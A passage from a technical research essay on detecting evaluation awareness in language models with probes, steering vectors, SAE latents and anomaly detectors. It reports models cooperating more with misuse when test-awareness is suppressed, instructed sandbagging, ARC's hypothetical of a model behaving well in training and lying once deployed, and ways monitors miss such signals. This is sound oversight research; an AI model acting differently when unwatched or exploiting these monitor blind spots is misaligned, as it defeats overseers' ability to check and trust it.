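Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an internal study of a commercial model. The team recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and one not, and subtracted one from the other at every layer. This produced four sets of vectors:

- The first averaged many pairs of system prompts that described evaluation or non-evaluation settings.
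- The second used the same system prompts followed by a generic user message, read at the final token.
- The third contrasted an Assistant undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with an Assistant simply having a conversation.
- The fourth contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one.

Anthropic's interpretability team describes contrastive prompts as a way to deal with the large number of SAE features in a transcript, which can reach millions. The subtraction used with these prompts, like the one used for persona vectors, needs no frequency cutoff.

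The team then inhibited each vector during tests, at about the greatest strength that kept the model's output normal. The controls were vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Only the third vector had a sizeable effect in automated audits. Inhibiting it reduced verbalized awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero whichever vector the team inhibited, and scores on biology questions didn't change significantly.

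Anthropic gives two readings of this. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, in which cooperation with misuse increased but deception and power-seeking changed little.

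The Opus 4.6 card also looks at the SAE features whose activation changed most between training checkpoints. The team found nothing especially concerning, but the same analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests.

### Probes and steering in open models

Nguyen and colleagues trained probes at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using six datasets. They trained the chosen probe on questions such as whether the model was aware that it was being evaluated, each paired with a "yes" and a "no" answer. They tested it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark, and averaged its score over all tokens of each prompt. At layer 23, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. On four datasets designed to test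 deception, it classified 37% to 100% of prompts as tests, depending on the dataset.

They also told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, and steering with SAE latents from layer 50 recovered up to 25%. Adding a prompt sentence that suggested real deployment recovered 83%. A latent labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so the recovery from some latents related to testing or deception is weak evidence that evaluation awareness caused the underperformance.

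*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A direction distinguished prompts describing an evaluation from those describing real use with an AUROC of about 0.81, but it neither caused deliberate underperformance nor predicted which questions the model would get wrong on purpose.

Other steering experiments did change behaviour. Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the evaluation end of their probe direction. In three of them, verbalized awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth model's results were irregular, and strong steering sometimes made it return nothing.

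Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together. This moved the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points in either direction, while random vectors did not. Steering three other models at a single layer had very little effect.

Surprisingly, steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply with more harmful requests in Nayan and colleagues' experiment. In Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4.6, inhibiting the test vector increased cooperation with misuse, which suggests the opposite effect. A frequency filter that removed such a signal would therefore lose something that can affect behaviour, but nobody could tell in advance whether the signal makes a model safer.

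### Does the signal reflect belief or format?

Benchmark questions are often multiple choice and usually tidier than what people type into a chatbot. A probe trained to separate benchmarks from chats could learn these differences without detecting anything the model represents about being tested.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying the purpose and format of prompts independently. Benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, matched for length, provided the usual contrast. Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as tests in a casual format. A language model rewrote user prompts as multiple-choice or structured maths questions to represent real use in a benchmark format. The probes were applied to activations at the last token, and the table shows the share of each group that they classified as tests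 at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual tests | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first row is strong evidence that the usual training method produces a probe that detects format. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

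The second row is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer reveals it. But this probe was tested on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data. All the casual tests came from one dialogue dataset, and an opening line of dialogue contains little to suggest a test. The probe may have learned only to recognise each source.

A probe could also use word choice as a shortcut. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined the 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues and many others use for scoring. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions containing words such as "choice" and "would", while the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Nguyen and colleagues' controls for length and special characters couldn't detect this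 difference. A high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness, although Noël's result doesn't prove that Nguyen and colleagues' probe relied on word choice.

Noël also varied the wording used to build the probe. Six ways of announcing a test and six ways of announcing real use gave 36 pairs, all used with the same tasks. Two directions built from the same wording on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but for different wordings it was 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 when only the description of real use changed. This sensitivity to wording may also help explain why one of Anthropic's four vectors had a much larger effect than the others.

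These findings weaken comparisons between models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which averages probe scores over tokens, reports that the signal grows with model size. The trend remained after the one correction Noël could apply. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. Noël found that resampling the prompts typically moved the best layer across a quarter of the network, so the available data can't establish this shift.

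Nayan and colleagues offer evidence against the format reading. They had a language model rewrite the same 400 prompts, and one Gemma model's accuracy at distinguishing tests from real use fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98 on the rewrites. However, the two classes of prompt differ in subject as well as style, and rewording a prompt without changing its meaning leaves its subject the same.

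Their small experiment with SAEs again suggests a role for format. In Gemma-3-1B, no latent had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe direction, and most of the latents that differed strongly between tests and real use represented formatting. A label-based filter that removes formatting latents would therefore discard many of the latents that best separated tests from real use.

The format reading and the belief reading can both be true, because a model could infer from the format that it is being tested. A better question is whether the signal also responds to evidence other than format. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The model printed § on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 0.1% when told in the system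 prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the model was told that the conversation was an evaluation.

The questions had the same format each time, so format can't fully explain when the symbol appears. But the model may have accepted the system prompt's statement as true. Without such a statement, § mostly tracked the test-question cues that the original model tended to mention in its reasoning. The original model also expressed suspicion about users' intent, but this was slightly negatively associated with the symbol.

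### Which tokens carry the signal?

As with persona vectors, scores averaged over tokens don't show density, and none of these studies reports the density of an SAE latent for evaluation awareness. Nguyen and colleagues plotted their probe's activation for each token but describe the plots only in general terms. Prompts classified as tests often contained structured elements, and maths questions in real chats could also produce test-like activations.

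Donnelly and colleagues compared positions most directly. They used § as the label and tried to predict it from activations at 11 positions, all before the symbol appeared. The best position was in the tokens that open the Assistant's turn, just before the reasoning. There, the best of ten probes reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into words the model is disposed to produce, reached 0.717.

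On WildChat, the same probe scored 0.794 at the start of the Assistant's turn and 0.640 at the first point in the reasoning. Deeper into the reasoning, the probes' scores on this dataset fell close to chance. They rose again in the answer, but that sample was smaller and less balanced because it included only answers in which § had not yet appeared.

This pattern would fit a model that stores its assessment at the turn boundary and retrieves it through attention when needed, much like the immersion latent that Danilov and colleagues found at a single newline. Such a signal would have a low density, so a frequency cutoff would probably keep it. The model may instead keep representing the assessment during its reasoning, but in a direction that these probes don't read. The experiment's scores are too modest to show which explanation is right.

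Two other results suggest that reading only one token position can miss the signal. In Nemotron-49B, Heidari and colleagues' probe separated tests from real use at the last token of the prompt only in the first few layers, and was near chance in later layers. When they averaged over all tokens, it also worked in the middle layers.

*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested probes on text generated by models that had been trained to write more Python type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds) in settings that resembled evaluations. After the researchers removed every detected mention of evaluation from the reasoning, probes trained on tasks unrelated to coding still distinguished these settings from ones that didn't resemble evaluations, scoring 0.81 on one model's responses and 0.71 on another's. Information about the setting therefore remains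 readable after the prompt ends, although the code also differs between the settings, which could help a probe.

A study of output probabilities comes closer to following the signal through time. Aranguri, in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, measured how likely a model was to write "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary in its reasoning. If $c$ is the text so far and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the tokens of that sentence, the score is

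$$P(s \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

For Kimi K2.5, this score separated a set of safety tests from WildChat prompts with an AUROC of 0.74 before any reasoning. Taking the highest score at any boundary in one sample of reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.79. Counting explicit mentions of testing reached only 0.75, even with 100 samples per prompt.

The score depended mostly on the prompt. Whether a prompt ever led to an explicit mention in 100 attempts explained 24.9% of the variance in the score, while whether the particular attempt contained one explained 0.4%. So a model can be disposed to suspect a test from the start of its reasoning, to much the same degree whether or not it mentions the suspicion. But a stable probability doesn't require a latent that is active on every token, because the model could recompute the probability at each sentence boundary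 by attending to the prompt.

In its Opus 4.6 study, Anthropic took 50 random tokens from the model's output in each blackmail test and gave their activations to an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. The team counted a transcript as showing unverbalized awareness if the description of any of the 50 tokens mentioned being in an evaluation. The share of transcripts that met this criterion was very high without steering and remained fairly high when the team inhibited the test vector.

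This shows that awareness is common across transcripts, but not that it is common across tokens. If the signal is present on a share $q$ of tokens, the chance of finding it at least once is

$$1 - (1-q)^{50}.$$

A signal on 5% of tokens would turn up in about 92% of transcripts. The rule also magnifies errors, since an oracle that wrongly mentioned evaluation on 2% of tokens would flag about 64% of transcripts that contain no signal. Comparing the share of sampled tokens that the oracle flagged with the share it flags in ordinary conversations would give a rough estimate of the signal's density.

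### Test-only data and mixed traffic

If a model represents "this is a test" at full strength on every token of every test and never elsewhere, the signal is constant in a dataset of only tests, so an SAE can store it in its decoder bias. In real traffic where one token in a thousand comes from a test, the same signal has a density of 0.1%, low enough to pass the 10%, 2% and 1% cutoffs.

Real models don't detect every test, and they sometimes classify real use as a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into written explanations. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on that work, the explanations indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The explanations can contain false claims,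 so this figure is rough, but it suggests that the signal can vary even within a single benchmark.

How often Donnelly and colleagues' model printed § shows how much the choice of dataset could matter. The densities in the table are hypothetical. They assume that all conversations are the same length and that the signal occurs only in conversations where § appears, either on every token or on one token in 50.

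| Dataset | Conversations with § | Density if on every token | Density if on one token in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 2.0% |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 63.2% | 63.2% | 1.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

If the signal covers whole conversations, a 10% cutoff would remove it on every dataset except HarmBench, including the real conversations in WildChat. Ordinary traffic might trigger the signal less often than WildChat, where some users were probably testing the chatbot. If the signal occupies one token in 50, it passes a 10% cutoff on every dataset, and a 1% cutoff removes it only on the two benchmarks where the model most often recognises a test.

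A balanced set of tests and ordinary chats is useful for finding the signal, but it gives a poor measure of the signal's density. A signal that is active throughout every test and in no ordinary chat would have a density of about 50% in this set, so all three cutoffs would remove the latent that best separates tests from chats.

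## What does a probe do with a signal that never varies?

Training a probe involves no frequency cutoff, but a probe can still miss a persistent signal. Suppose researchers want to detect deceptive answers and take all their training examples from tests. If the model represents "this is a test" equally strongly in every example, that signal doesn't help distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, so its weight in the finished probe depends on how the researchers train the probe.

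### One informative coordinate and one constant

Most probes use logistic regression. Let each activation have just two coordinates: $u$, which tends to differ between honest and deceptive answers, and a second that equals $c$ on every training example. The probe computes a score called a logit,

$$z_i = w\,u_i + v\,c + b,$$

and converts it to a probability of deception, $\sigma(z_i) = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and $v$ and the intercept $b$ to lower a loss $L$, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels $y_i$ (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest). If $r$ is the average of $\sigma(z_i) - y_i$ over the training set, then

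$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = c\,r .$$

The constant coordinate and the intercept affect the logit only through the sum $vc + b$. Every split of that sum between them fits the data equally well, so the training method determines which split the probe learns.

An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w^2 + v^2)$ to the loss and usually doesn't penalize the intercept. If $v$ isn't zero, setting it to zero and adding $vc$ to the intercept keeps every logit the same and lowers the penalty, so the best solution has $v = 0$.

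Plain gradient descent has no such preference. With a learning rate $\eta$, each step changes $b$ by $-\eta r$ and $v$ by $-\eta c r$. If both start at zero, $v = cb$ at every step. An input that lacks the signal then has a logit that differs by

$$-vc = -c^2 b .$$

Subtracting the mean before training makes the constant coordinate zero on every example. The gradient for its weight is then also zero, so the weight stays at its initial value.

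In an invented case with $c = 2$, half the training answers have $u = 1$, and 90% of those are deceptive. The other half have $u = 0$, and 10% of those are deceptive. The best fit has $w = 4.39$ and $vc + b = -2.20$. The table gives the predicted probability of deception for an answer with $u = 0$.

| Training method | $b$ | $v$ | Signal present | Signal absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak L2 penalty, free intercept | −2.20 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
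| Plain gradient descent from zero | −0.44 | −0.88 | 10% | 39% |
| Gradient descent after subtracting the mean | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, the probe works on tests but raises false alarms in real use. Someone reading its weights might also conclude that being tested is evidence of honesty, but the training data can't show this. The negative weight comes only from coding $u$ as 0 and 1. If $u$ were coded as −1 and 1, both $b$ and $v$ would have stayed at zero.

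The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. The factor $c$ then drops out, $v$ roughly equals $b$ when $c$ is positive, and the last figure in the second row becomes 32%. This case is realistic, since *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of Adam to train its probes.

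Real probes often have more dimensions than training examples, in which case some set of weights separates the classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights then never converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) showed that the weights' direction slowly approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. The relation $v = cb$ still holds at every step of plain gradient descent.

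### What preprocessing removes

Researchers usually process activations before or instead of training a classifier. The common operations differ in which always-active signals they cancel.

| Operation | Cancels | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the dataset's own mean | The constant part of every signal | Variation around it |
| Subtract the mean of a reference dataset | What both datasets share | Signals constant in one dataset and rarer in the other |
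| Take the difference between class means | Signals equally strong, on average, in both classes | Signals that differ between classes, even if constant within each |
| Standardise each coordinate | The constant part, and differences in scale | Variation, enlarged where it was small |
| Remove the top principal components | Always-present signals whose strength varies a lot | Constant signals and weak variation |

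Mean-centring can recover a constant signal if the mean comes from other text. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) built vectors to steer a model towards a genre of story by averaging its activations over stories of that genre and subtracting the average over a sample of general training text. Without this step, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all pointed towards the same words, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the subtraction, the fantasy vector pointed towards "enchanted" and "mystical". In a separate test on GPT-J, where the vectors had to trigger simple tasks such as naming a country's capital, centring raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer but didn't help at every layer.

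If a signal has strength $c$ on all of the target text and on a share $q$ of the reference text, the subtraction leaves $c(1-q)$. For a persona that is active in every chat, the subtraction keeps almost all of the signal when the reference text is web pages and removes it when the reference text is other chats.

The same arithmetic applies to differences between class means. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built their deception direction from pairs in which the assistant's words were identical and only the system prompt differed, describing the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. As with persona vectors, subtraction cancels whatever the two sides share, including any general representation of being an assistant. The instructed character remains because it differs between the two sides, even if it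 is constant throughout each conversation.

A nearly constant signal is harder to predict. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions that runs from the plain difference in means to one adjusted for the variation within each class. If the coordinates vary independently, one with a gap $\delta$ between the class means and a within-class variance $\sigma^2$ gets a weight proportional to

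$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}.$$

An exactly constant coordinate has no gap and gets no weight. But a coordinate with a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 separates the classes exactly as well as a much steadier one for which both are 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, the steadier coordinate gets ten times as much weight as the other, and with $\lambda = 1$ it gets about a fifth as much. In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best probes used more of the adjustment than the best steering directions did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A probe can therefore depend on a faint, steady signal that has little influence on the steering vector for the same concept.

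Standardisation has a similar effect because it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. A coordinate with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 looks unremarkable in training. When the signal is absent, its standardised value is $(0-2)/0.05 = -40$, so even a weight of 0.1 moves the logit by −4. This happens only if the researcher standardises new data with the training statistics, since recomputing the mean on the new data hides the change.

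Principal components are the directions along which a dataset varies most, measured after subtracting the mean. An exactly constant signal has no variance, so removing the top components doesn't affect it. It removes signals that are always present but vary widely, such as position in the text. *All-But-The-Top*, an older method for word vectors, removes both kinds of signal because it subtracts the mean before removing the top components. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) applies this method to whole texts.

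*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) goes further than subtracting the mean and deletes the mean's direction, treating it as an extra component. This loses more information. After subtraction, an input without the constant signal still stands out at $-c$, but if the mean points along that signal, deletion makes inputs with and without it look the same.

Removing components can make emotion vectors better at recognising emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes the standard method, which averages the activations over stories about each emotion, subtracts the mean over all 171 emotions, and removes the components that explain half of the variance in neutral text. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested the last step on two small Qwen2.5 models with eight emotions.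 At the layers they chose, a single component explained over 99% of the variance in neutral text. This component may come from a massive activation at the first token, whose share of the average would vary with the length of the text. Removing the neutral components raised the average AUROC for recognising emotions from about 0.61 to 0.89.

But the same step did not help trained probes. Probes that predicted whether tweets were positive or negative from the eight emotion scores reached 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy with the raw directions, and about 0.6 points less with the cleaned ones. This makes sense because a trained probe, unlike a fixed direction, can learn weights that cancel a nuisance signal the scores share.

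### Which tokens does the probe read?

A probe has to turn a response's many activation vectors into one score. This step, called pooling, can use only the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest score at any token. None of these methods helps a probe use a signal that is equally strong in every training example, because the signal adds the same amount to every pooled score. The choice of method matters for signals that persist throughout some responses and are absent from others.

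Suppose the probe's score at each token has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A weak signal adds 0.2 to the score at all 200 tokens of a response. Averaging over the response keeps the 0.2 and reduces the noise's standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. The table gives approximate AUROCs for this signal and for a brief one that adds 5 at a single random token. The window column gives the results of splitting the response into 20 windows and taking the highest window average.

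| Signal | Last token | Highest token | Highest ten-token window | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 at every token | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 5 at one token | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Noise in real text is correlated between neighbouring tokens, so averaging helps less than it would if the noise were independent. A probe on the last token can also do better, since attention lets the model gather evidence there from earlier tokens.

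Experiments broadly fit the pattern. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of three behaviours. One was whether a conversation is high-stakes, which depends on the whole situation. On real conversations unlike the training data, the three probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.737 to 0.774, while the two last-token probes had 0.686 and 0.687. For sycophancy the order reversed, and a last-token probe did best at 0.879. The replies in that dataset followed a template, and sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies differed mainly in their final words, so averaging over all the tokens diluted the difference.

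*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over tokens consistently beat using the last token for finding a language's direction, and one would expect a language signal at nearly every token. Hallucinations may occupy only a few words, and for them *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that taking each feature's maximum across tokens beat averaging in all twelve settings. Sadeghi and Becker saw smaller differences. For sentiment in reviews, averaging gained 0.006 to 0.015 over the last token, which wasn't significant after correction. For truthfulness, it lost 0.007 to 0.016. Taking the maximum was worse for both, though for this they used a direction fitted only at last tokens.

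A probe can also learn how much to weight each token if it has enough examples. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), learned weights did consistently worse than a plain average when the training classes were unbalanced.

Companies that monitor for misuse have a strong reason to move away from averaging over the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on requests buried in very long prompts full of code. The linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of these attacks. A probe that summed the highest scores of 20 learned detectors missed none, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The probe they selected uses the highest weighted average over any ten-token window. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

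A short window works well for attacks that occupy a small part of a prompt. The toy calculation suggests it would work less well for a faint persona or a faint suspicion of being tested, which becomes clear only over hundreds of tokens. Kramár and colleagues weren't looking for such signals. A monitor meant to catch both these signals and brief attacks would need a long average as well as a short window.

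### When the data change

There are good reasons to discard constant signals. A signal that is constant in a dataset cannot help separate its classes, so removing it loses nothing there. Removing it can also make a probe safer to use elsewhere. In the worked example, only the probes that gave the constant no weight still worked when it disappeared.

In practice, a probe can put some weight on the constant signal's direction, because other things vary along it. If the probe's weight vector is $a$ and the signal has strength $c$ along a unit vector $d$, losing the signal changes every logit by $-c\,(a \cdot d)$. Inputs in the new dataset keep the same ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change and only the threshold is wrong. This failure doesn't show up in a study that reports only AUROC within each dataset.

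*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) reports that a direction for detecting breaches of written rules transferred between datasets far better than its threshold did. The direction was a difference in means, tested on each of eleven datasets after being built from the other ten. Its average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the direction came from the same dataset and 0.557 for random directions. Counting words also gave 0.728, so the direction may reflect vocabulary. A fixed threshold carried between domains produced false-positive rates of 77% to 94%.

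One remedy is to move the threshold to the average score of the new data. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), this raised balanced accuracy by 2 points on average across fourteen models and five safety benchmarks. Balanced accuracy fell by more than a point in 13 of the 70 model-benchmark combinations, and in ten of those the AUROC was below 0.70, so the scores already ranked examples poorly. In *NEO* (2025), a study of corrupted images, much of the change in a network's activations was also an offset shared by all inputs, and re-centring largely removed it.

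Other failures can't come from an offset. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception. Its AUROCs on three other deception datasets were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on those datasets, using only the top 100 components of the role-play data, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the information was present but the original probe weighted it badly. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), safety probes fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860 on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. Choosing a new threshold on matched examples still left error rates of 23% to 33%.

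A constant condition can cause this more serious kind of failure if it changes how the model represents the classes. Work on truth directions has a clear example. A model's activations can contain one direction that separates true from false in the same way for all statements, and another that reverses when a statement is negated. In training data with no negations, the two are indistinguishable and a probe will use both. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7 of one model, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. If the two are perpendicular, the true-minus-false directions for plain and negated statements have a cosine similarity of

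$$\frac{0.10 - 0.38}{0.10 + 0.38} \approx -0.58 .$$

A probe trained on plain statements at that layer would tend to classify true negated statements as false. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves more generally that, in a simple setting, a probe trained in one fixed context transfers to another exactly to the extent that the class directions in the two contexts align.

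Subtracting the mean doesn't fix this, because the context changes the difference between the classes as well as their average. Training on varied contexts helps. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance, while a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. A deception probe trained only on the default Assistant could fail the same way when the model adopts another persona, though none of these studies tested that.

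A researcher may also want to measure the signal that stays constant. A deception probe trained only on tests can't measure whether the model represents its situation as a test, even if the probe detects deception accurately. Re-centring on new data causes a similar problem during monitoring. If every transcript in a batch is deceptive, the average score rises too, so a threshold set at that average flags only about half of them, the same share it would flag if every transcript were honest.

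## What do anomaly detection and model comparison subtract away?

A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, and researchers may have none for a hidden objective or a new kind of deception. Anomaly detection and model diffing can work without them. An anomaly detector compares a model's activations on a new input with its activations on trusted inputs, while model diffing compares two versions of a model on the same text. Both methods remove whatever the two sides of the comparison share. Anomaly detection therefore removes a signal that the model carries on every input, but model diffing can make that signal stand out clearly if the other version lacks it.

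### Distance from trusted behaviour

The usual detector starts with a set of trusted inputs. Researchers run the model on them and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its activations. They then score a new activation vector $x$ by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

which measures how far $x$ lies from the mean, with each direction scaled by its normal variation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses the square root of this score, which ranks inputs in the same order.

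Suppose a signal has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the trusted data. In this one dimension, the score is $((x-5)/0.5)^2$. A new input with the signal at its usual strength scores 0, and an input without it scores 100. If the signal had been absent from the trusted data, with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, the two scores would be swapped. The formula doesn't depend on whether the signal is good or bad, so the detector finds departures from the model's usual behavior but not faults in that behavior.

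If the trusted data come from Anthropic's model with a hidden objective, for instance, features active in all its chats count as normal. If the trusted data are all tests, ordinary use counts as anomalous.

The signal may also be present in only some of the trusted inputs. Suppose a share $q$ of them have the signal at strength 5 and the rest have it at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The mean is then $5q$ and the variance is $25q(1-q) + 0.25$.

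| Trusted inputs with the signal | Score of an input with it | Score of an input without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 1% | 49 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 |

A little contamination makes the detector much worse because it increases the variance as well as moving the mean. At 50% contamination, the detector can't distinguish the two kinds of input.

Real detectors also add up scores from many directions. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed directions, ordinary variation alone gives a total of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An extra 100 from one signal is barely noticeable, and an extra 16 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

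If a signal never varies, its variance is zero and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Adding a small number such as 0.01 to each variance solves this, and gives an input without the signal a score of $25/0.01 = 2{,}500$. Another solution is to discard every direction in which the trusted data don't vary, but then a missing signal doesn't affect the score. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) discarded these directions for one of its detectors because it had fewer trusted examples than dimensions.

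### Unusual reasons for an output

A more ambitious aim is to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, even when both input and output look ordinary. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on AI alignment theory, calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the model's weights produce these predictions, then check whether it also holds for a new input. If a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the predicted image looks the same, but the explanation no longer holds.

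ARC also considers a model that chooses its outputs to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it predicts videos accurately because it has worked out that it must to survive. Once deployed, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. ARC hopes to detect the change because the answers vary with the model's beliefs in training, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but vary with its strategy in deployment.

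But the goal is the same in both cases, so it belongs to the baseline. A successful detector might flag the moment when the model acts against its developers, but it would give no warning during training. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner explicitly treats the model's behaviour on trusted inputs as normal by definition. He notes that for a model that behaves well until it can take over, the "trusted" data are just the ordinary training data. If such a model checked on every training input whether a takeover would succeed, the checking would count as normal too, and only the answer "yes" would be new.

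### Tests on quirky and backdoored models

Researchers need models with a known anomaly to test these detectors. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and use a faulty rule of thumb when it names Bob. The detectors learned from Alice's easy questions and had to separate her hard questions from Bob's. An early version reached an average AUROC of 0.95. However, EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out that a detector could separate them perfectly by checking only for the name. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a prompt without it was anomalous regardless of how the model reached its answer.

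Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character and kept the names in the test prompts out of the trusted data. On Mistral 7B, this made the Mahalanobis detector worse or no better on every dataset but one. The detector's average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors often scored close to 1 on arithmetic. On questions about city populations and on sentiment, Llama had learned to answer differently for the two characters, but the average AUROC across all detectors was close to chance.

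Johnston and colleagues also tried SAE latents. One detector counts the latents that fire on a new input but never fired on the trusted data. They mention no density cutoff, but this count has a similar effect because a latent that fired even once on trusted data can never add to the score. Neither can a latent that stops firing. The detector averaged 0.737 on Llama, and its scores across datasets and layers had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, so switching from raw activations to latents made almost no difference.

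Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss $\ell$ responds, both on trusted examples $z_i$ and on the model's own output $\hat y$ for a new input $x$. The score is the average correlation,

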